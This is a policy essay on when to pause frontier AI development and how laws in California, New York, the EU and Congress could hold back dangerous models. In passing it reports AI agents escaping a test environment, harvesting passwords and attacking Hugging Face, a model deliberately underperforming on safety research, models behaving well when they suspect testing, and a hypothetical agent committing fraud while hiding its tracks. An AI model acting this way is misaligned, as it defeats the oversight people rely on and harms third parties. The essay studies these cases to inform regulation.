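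On his figures, delay is easier to justify than the 97% makes it seem. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would have saved them all, a year's delay would save lives on balance if it cut the risk of superintelligence killing everyone by more than about 0.8 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9%.

In Bostrom's analysis, it is often best to develop advanced AI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. Researchers could then study the actual system instead of guessing about it, and he expects safety work to progress fastest during this period. But the system must be safe to keep and study during the pause. If it could escape from its developer, the decisive risk would come before anyone decided to deploy it. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do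 more harm than good.

The calculation deliberately counts only people who are alive now. This is its largest omission, since extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work found that very long delays could, in theory, be worthwhile if future people are given weight. When he introduced *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on an online forum, he stressed that choosing the best date overall would also require considering other important factors. One reader there still feared that people would quote the calculation as a general argument for moving fast.

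### Danger from standing still and danger from moving

Delay can also change the danger. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risk, which builds up the longer people remain in a situation, from step risk, which comes from moving to a new one. A mountaineer faces state risk each night at high altitude and step risk on each stretch of the climb. Climbing more slowly adds nights without removing stretches, so it helps only if the mountaineer uses the extra time to reduce the danger.

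State risk can be a reason for or against building advanced AI. A world without advanced AI still faces a risk of war and pandemics every year, and a safe system might prevent some of them. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, compared this continuing danger with the one-off danger of launching such a system, and was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder added that selfish people who valued their own survival would accept even larger risks.

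Once dangerous AI systems exist, they become a source of state risk themselves. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, published in November, applies the distinction to an irreversible loss of human control. The model covers the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. A company divides its computing power between serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer. The danger per month is

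[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × speed] × *e*^(−*S*).

Here *F* is how capable the best model is, *h* is the state risk of having such a model, and *k* is the step risk of each advance. *S* is what the company has learned about safety, which reduces both kinds of risk by the same proportion. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, which makes a catastrophe more likely if safety research achieves nothing. In one version, a rule that limits capability research and delays the end of the period by a year raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

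The result is very different if safety research works. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. In Gan's alternative, the company spends the first 12 months using all its computing power for safety research, then follows its original programme a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so the same capability research takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%.

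That 8% already allows for safety research being less productive than expected. Gan asks what a regulator could guarantee if it wanted to keep the monthly danger below a ceiling and delay no advance by more than a year. This plan meets both limits if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the model's central estimate, and the risk at that lower bound is 8%. If productivity matches the central estimate, the risk is 2%. Below 57%, no plan could meet both limits, and Gan leaves open whether one could between 57% and 69%.

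Customers would lose 13% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received over five years. They would get nothing for the first 30 months, and it is hard to imagine any company accepting that voluntarily. If regulators could be sure that safety research was as productive as the central estimate, a plan with seven and a half months of initial research would reduce the loss to 4.1% and leave a risk of 8%.

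Nobody has measured most of these inputs. The 75%, the 18 months and the year of available delay are judgments by the AI Futures Project. Gan works out how productive safety research is from another of the project's judgments, that a regime of safety checks would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. The model therefore shows what follows if safety research is effective, but provides no evidence that it is. Gan also cites much lower estimates of the danger. Forecasters put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and in surveys the typical AI researcher gave a 5% to 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

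The model also leaves out rivals' decisions. Its one-year limit stands for the time a competitor would need to catch up. If another company reached the same capabilities at full speed, the careful company's low risk would not protect anyone from the rival's system. Gan also assumes that the company obeys the rule and that the danger ends once AI surpasses the top experts. That last assumption is optimistic if the most capable systems would be the hardest to control.

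The model is still useful for deciding when to pause. Gan values a short pause as

*m* × *A* − *w*,

where *m* is the safety knowledge gained in a month, *A* is all the danger still ahead and *w* is the danger of standing still for that month. This resembles the inequality in the worked example, with learning on one side and the cost of waiting on the other. At the start, most of the danger lies ahead and the existing model is fairly safe, so a month is worth a great deal. With the usual amount of safety research, its value turns negative just before month 16, because the current model is by then dangerous to keep running and little remains to protect.

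Gan's central case therefore favours pausing early, whereas Bostrom often favours a pause near the end. They disagree mainly about when safety research is most productive. If Gan assumes that this research becomes three times as productive over the period and that half of what researchers learn early is useless later, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves from the beginning to month nine. Starting then leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for starting at once. If people are unsure which view is right, three percentage points is a fairly small added risk to accept for starting early.

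A company can act early without slowing down. A companion paper, Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a company that moves computing power from customers to safety research and leaves its capability research alone, so every advance arrives on its original date. If the company does most of the extra safety work early, the risk falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. Customers receive 11.5% less service over the period than they otherwise would. The remaining risk is much higher than in the learn-first plan, but this approach gives a rival no extra time to catch up.

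### When precaution forbids everything

These calculations need probabilities that nobody knows. The strong form of the precautionary principle avoids them by ruling out anything that might cause serious harm until somebody has shown that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this can forbid every course of action, because precautions create risks too. A country that rejects nuclear power may burn more coal, which also kills people. The strong principle would likewise forbid both building superintelligence, because it might kill everyone, and banning it, because people might die of diseases it could have cured.

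In a 2006 article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein defended two narrower principles for precaution. Governments should be willing to pay something to keep their options open when a harm may be irreversible, as Arrow and Fisher had argued, and they should take even unlikely catastrophes seriously. In both cases they should still consider what the precaution costs and what new dangers it creates. Sunstein warned that the size of a loss matters as well as its irreversibility, since a death, a lost year and a felled tree are all irreversible.

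He accepted that it can make sense to avoid the worst possible outcome when nobody can estimate the probabilities, especially if doing so doesn't mean giving up too much. In the worked example, this rule rejects deployment because the worst outcome is a loss of 200, and it would do so even if the chance of that loss were one in a billion. The rule also doesn't help if refusing the technology could lead to something just as bad. Suppose that each period without the system carries a 0.1% chance of a pandemic that would also cause a loss of 200, and that a good system would prevent it. The worst outcome is then the same whether the government permits the system or bans it.

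Even rough probabilities help here. The pandemic adds about 0.2 to the average loss from waiting one period, so the chance of learning must be about 11.5%, up from 9.5%, to justify the wait. With these numbers, a short delay is still easy to defend, but a permanent ban is much harder to defend because it gives up the 9 that deployment is worth even if nobody learns anything more. Miotti and other supporters of a ban have to show either that the danger is well above 5% or that the loss is far more than ten times the gain. They also have to show that further research would not make the system safe enough in time.

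## What rules that apply before harm now require

Holding back a dangerous system is worthwhile only if a government can do it. That requires a rule that takes effect early enough, someone to check that the developer complies, and someone with the power to stop the work while people can still switch the system off. The July break-in is a useful test of each law because the agents first got onto the internet 46 days before they attacked Hugging Face.

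### California's first attempt

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required much more of developers than the state's present law does. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing $500 million in damage. From 2026, independent auditors would have checked compliance every year.

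At first, the bill let the attorney general sue a developer for breaking any of these duties. Anthropic and others objected, and in August 2024 legislators narrowed that power so that the state could seek civil penalties only if a breach had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The state could still ask a judge to order a careless company to change its practices before either condition was met. The imminence test is hard to meet for loss of control, because few judges would call even an alarming risk, such as a 5% chance of disaster within two years, imminent.

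Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed even the weaker version that September. He objected that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of their use and might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. He then convened a group of experts. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, used their recommendations to turn another bill, SB 53, into a disclosure law, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

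### The laws that passed

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, which is the closest the act comes to covering a test like OpenAI's. The act does not provide for inspections or give any official the power to hold back a model.

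Ziosi and colleagues defend this approach, which they call "trust but verify". They expect SB 53 to ease a dilemma much like Collingridge's by giving the state evidence to base later laws on. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also treats mandatory transparency as the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

New York's RAISE Act originally went further and would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to drop that ban and bring the act close to SB 53. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million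 for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315, which also centres on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports.

Legislators in both California and New York gave up the provisions most likely to stop a dangerous model so that they could pass a law at all.

The EU's AI Act is stronger. It presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, examine the model and have it restricted or withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on August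 2, 2026, 12 days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in.

A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties. Developers who follow it must always assess four risks, including loss of control, and must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, even if nobody is hurt. So European officials could hear about an event like the July break-in when California's would not. However, the act exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market, and withdrawing a model from sale in Europe does not shut it down in a San Francisco laboratory.

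### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Several federal proposals use almost the same words.

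This is a reasonable way to decide which dangers a company must plan for, because a plan concerns what could happen, but it is a bad way to decide which incidents the company must report to the state. California requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes at least one death or injury, though the casualties need not reach 50. The developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around safety controls, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the developer judges that the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

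The objection to these thresholds is that they leave out the harmless-looking events that will probably precede a dangerous loss of control. They also count each incident separately. If a company lost control of its agents 80 times and each case did $10 million of damage, the total would be $800 million, but each case would reach only 1% of the $1 billion threshold. Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Ziosi and colleagues, who support SB 53, also want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

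A high threshold protects a small office from too many trivial reports. But if companies filed 30,000 reports a year and each took an hour to read, California would need 15 people working 2,000 hours a year each, which it could afford. Companies could also send most cases in a monthly batch and telephone only about the worst.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, had a better definition of what developers must report. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, developers would report any loss of control or theft of a model's weights, even if no one was injured. But the government could suspend work on a model only if it found a "present or impending" risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. Under the bill, officials might have learned in May that OpenAI's agents were getting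 onto the internet and still have had no grounds to stop the tests. They might have had grounds by mid-July, when agents were reading hundreds of the company's passwords, but Hugging Face had already been hacked.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of roughly the same size, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) reported that Anthropic's spokesperson stressed the bill's other duties, including testing, independent evaluation and strong security. Although those duties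 might well prevent some accidents, they don't help an official who has good reason to worry about a model but can't yet show that a disaster is close.

### Three bills before Congress

In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed compulsory testing of the most powerful models by the Department of Energy before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. For a while, much of the argument was about whether Congress should override state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes an early draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have displaced much of SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block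 unsafe models*, reported on a September Senate draft that would have done something similar.

By December 2026 there were three serious proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how a model comes to be blocked. None would override stronger state laws.

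| Bill | Before release | Who examines the models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan, revised) | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The developer needs approval | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer) | The model must meet government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company |

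The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have the government license private verifiers. The largest developers would have to hire one and give it access to their records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the government would need a new finding to renew it.

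The verifiers were to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. That standard includes losses the company could never pay for, which the threat of a lawsuit does not. It could still be very permissive. A model with expected benefits of $100 billion would pass despite a 0.9% chance of a $10 trillion disaster, because

0.009 × $10 trillion = $90 billion.

The MONITOR Act would do more to stop such a model, since the developer could not release it without permission. Hashim and colleagues call this a licensing regime and think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the same administration had earlier set out to dismantle AI regulation it considered burdensome. But a licence to release a model comes too late if the model escapes during development, and one of the models in the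 July break-in was still unreleased.

Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before it released them. It is the only one of the three bills designed to have a government employee present during something like the June 27 alert. Its usefulness would depend on details, including whether a hacking test on an unfinished model counts as internal use. It has one Republican sponsor, Maloy, while the other two bills have none. That is limited Republican support, but the sponsors released the text only in early December and are still asking for comments.

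The bill's greatest weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, which would match its fastest response to a past accident, the evaluators might not start work until September 2028. On the trend that AISI cited, the hacking tasks that AI can complete alone would become about 14 times longer in those 18 months. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best researchers before then. Until the evaluators started, the government could halt a dangerous model but would have no staff inside the companies to tell it when to do so. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave officials only 180 days to write the main rules. Congress could give the SAFE AI Act the same deadline, or send in a few evaluators at once and leave the detailed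 standards for later.

### Evaluators and liability in one bill

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, such as Hugging Face. Trahan has put liability in a separate bill, the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026) says in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that this bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

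A Rhode Island bill shows how a rule on unintended actions could work. Weil (2025), who helped design the bill, imagines in *The case for AI liability* that a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides to send fraudulent emails and steal people's identities, and covers its tracks so well that a careful user would not notice. Under existing Rhode Island law, the victims would face the usual problem of naming a precaution that would have prevented this. Under the bill, they would have to show that the agent's conduct would be unlawful if a human did it, and that neither the user nor anybody who modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then have to pay. Where the law requires a particular state of mind, the court would presume that the agent had whatever state of mind it would infer from the same behavior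 in a human, unless the developer rebutted this.

Evaluators and liability each make up for a weakness in the other. A developer that has passed an inspection has little reason to do more unless it will have to pay for accidents. Plaintiffs often cannot find out what happened inside a company, but an evaluator who was there would have records. Evaluators can also act against the risk of a disaster too large for the company to pay for, where liability is weakest. Shavell recommended combining regulation and liability for much the same reason.

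Combining inspections with liability fails if passing an inspection protects a company from being sued. Dean Ball proposes partial immunity of this kind for certified developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, opposes this and argues that complying with a federal scheme should not even create a presumption against liability. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) likewise treats liability for severe harms as the way to enforce a developer's other duties. Liability under the SAFE AI Act would still fall well short of Weil's full scheme if courts made developers pay only for harm that had happened. Under that rule, OpenAI would have owed Hugging Face its clean-up costs but nothing for any worse accident the agents might have caused.

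### Limits on speed

Pacing limits how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, whereas a licence or an inspection deals with one model at a time. The AI Futures Project proposed a form of pacing in August 2026, as did Dario Amodei of Anthropic in September. The SAFE AI Act is the first bill in Congress to include pacing. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to set and obey limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

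Limits on inputs such as chips and electricity are easier to enforce than limits on capabilities, because inspectors can count chips and read electricity meters. But input limits don't account for better algorithms. If a rule lets a developer double its computing power each year, and better algorithms make each chip three times as productive over that year, effective computing power grows sixfold. A limit on capabilities avoids this problem because it applies to what a model can do, however the company built it. For example, if the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will grow about sixfold in a year, and a regulator could permit only a doubling. Once a company reached that limit, it would have to stop training or keep the model locked away.

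But capability limits depend on honest measurements. A company that wanted to go faster could use weak tests, and a model that held back, as OpenAI's Astra did on safety research, would appear less capable than it was. Using both kinds of limit would be sensible, because it would be harder for a developer to hide both chips and capabilities than to hide either one.

The oversight power may matter more than either limit. METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI helping with research. Once AI does most of that research, a company can speed up without buying more chips, and humans may no longer understand the work well enough to notice a problem. Requiring people to approve each major experiment would slow the research and leave a record that an evaluator could check.

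### Prohibition

Supporters of a ban want to avoid judging whether each new model is safe, but they have difficulty deciding where the ban should start because nobody can tell exactly which training run would produce a superintelligence. If a law forbade only superintelligence itself, officials might not know that a company had broken it until they had lost control.

A workable ban therefore has to forbid something earlier and easier to measure. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a limit of about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024, with international monitoring for anyone who has more. Eight such chips, running continuously, would take roughly 1,000 years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that SB 53 uses as its threshold. The limit is so low in order to leave a wide margin for better algorithms that need less computation. But universities, hospitals and small companies also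 own clusters of more than eight chips, so inspectors would have to monitor many organizations that don't intend to build a superintelligence.

A ban on superintelligence need not be permanent. Bernie Sanders's bill would make it so, but an open statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 called for a prohibition only until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. A conditional ban is easier to defend if safety research might succeed, because it leaves open the chance of gaining the benefits later. But somebody would have to decide when scientists agree, and companies with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake would press for an early decision.

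### What officials can know

All these rules require officials to judge technology that its developers understand better. Weil argues that an approval system depends on regulators' ability to tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, which is hard when experts disagree about the basic facts. He adds that legislators need some agreement about the risks before they can pass strict rules, whereas courts can wait to see who is harmed.

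One answer is to hire people who understand the technology. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act's private verifiers because they could attract former AI company engineers and insurance industry veterans. The approach resembles Ball's private standards bodies, and the foundation traces it to "regulatory markets", which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed in 2023.

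The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

As under Ball's scheme, developers might choose the most lenient verifier. Anthropic's draft would forbid tying a verifier's payment to the result of an evaluation, but a developer could still switch verifiers the next year. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that issued mortgage bonds paid agencies to rate the bonds, and a bank that disliked one agency's approach could try another. The government could prevent developers from choosing lenient verifiers by assigning the verifiers itself.

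The government could also do the testing itself, as the SAFE AI Act proposes. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that with only about five frontier labs, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry. But it warns that a testing requirement would be limited by CAISI's capacity to keep up with every release. If CAISI placed 40 evaluators in each of five companies, it would need 200 people whom those companies would also like to hire. They would be expensive, but their cost would be tiny compared with what the companies spend on computing.

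Evaluators inside a company need to see the same alerts as its engineers and be free to report them, but they don't need to know more than the engineers do. An outsider who knew of both OpenAI's warnings in May and its server crash in July might have connected them. Schiff, who sponsored the MONITOR Act, called independent monitors within AI companies "one of the most promising suggestions" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). Monitors who spend every day with the engineers may come to share their view of what is normal, so agencies could rotate them between companies.

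### Tests that miss the danger

Better evaluators would still need good tests. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* supports compulsory verification but admits that adequate tests do not yet exist. Testers can learn a great deal by attacking a model, but they cannot say when they have tested it enough to call it safe.

An imperfect test can still be worth having. Return to the worked example, with its benefit of 20, loss of 200 and 5% chance of a bad system. Suppose a test catches 60% of bad systems and wrongly fails 10% of good ones. Deploying only a system that passes is worth

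0.95 × 0.9 × 20 − 0.05 × 0.4 × 200 = 13.1,

compared with 9 for deploying without a test. But if most bad systems recognise the test and behave well, it might catch only 10% of them. The value then falls to 8.1, so society would do better with no test at all. Since current models often suspect that they are being tested, an official with a list of passed tests can't be sure which of these two situations applies.

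This is a serious objection to any licence that depends mainly on a model's good behaviour, but a weaker one to rules about what the company does. An inspector can check whether a machine that runs hacking tests has a route to the internet, whether the company's monitors are switched on, and whether somebody answers a severe alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI failed the first two checks before the break-in. None of the checks requires predicting what a model will do, and a model can't pass them by behaving well. They would not contain a superintelligence if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, but they would probably have prevented the July accident.

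### When a breach costs only a fine

A developer that breaks one of these rules may face nothing worse than a fine. The case for early rules rejects fines as a remedy after an accident, but the state can collect a fine imposed before one, while the company is still solvent.

In the earlier example, a developer with $100 billion came out $1 billion ahead by skipping a $2 billion precaution, because it could never pay for the whole disaster. If a rule requires the precaution, the fine for skipping it needs to be only more than $1 billion to make the developer comply when inspectors are certain to notice a breach, or more than $2 billion when they notice half the time.

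To see whether the fines are that large, suppose the developer has annual revenue of $50 billion and breaks one rule for a year.

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Cost to this developer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | $1 million per violation per day | $365 million |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover | $1.5 billion |

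Only the European fine is large enough to make this developer buy the precaution, and only if the chance of being caught is above two-thirds. Penalties under the American state laws would need to be about 1,000 times higher. Those fines can still work where compliance is cheap, as with publishing a document, and a company may also comply to protect its reputation.

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a company that defied an emergency order would owe up to $10 million a day for each violation, and wilful defiance would be a crime. A company racing for a market worth hundreds of billions might accept the daily fine as a cost of doing business, but its managers are less likely to accept prison. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a similar pairing of civil penalties with emergency authority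 to stop dangerous models. An emergency order is the only penalty in these bills that acts on the AI system itself, but it has to be issued while the company can still obey it.

### Developers in other countries

A national law cannot bind a developer that has no business in the country. The EU partly addresses this by covering any company that offers its models in Europe, wherever it is based, but a developer can leave the European market and keep developing models.

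The objection is weaker for the United States than it first appears. Four American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, developed all the models behind the break-ins that companies confirmed in 2026, so a federal rule on containment would have applied to each of them. Complying would have taken them little time, so a foreign rival could not have gained much from it. The same is true of rules on incident reports and inspections.

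Unlike the other rules, pacing and prohibition are meant to delay development. If American companies are a year ahead, the government can slow them by up to a year before a rival catches up, which is the limit in Gan's model. After that, a slowdown at home protects people only if the rival slows down too. The Institute for Law & AI piece on China suggests that trade restrictions could support a pacing agreement between the United States and China. Each side would want proof that the other was complying, and limits on chips would be easier to verify than limits on capabilities because large data centres are hard to hide and use enormous amounts of electricity.

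Verification gets harder as smaller models become more capable, because inspectors can watch a few hundred data centres but not every office with a rack of computers. A treaty signed after dangerous models can run on such equipment would be much harder to enforce than one signed before.
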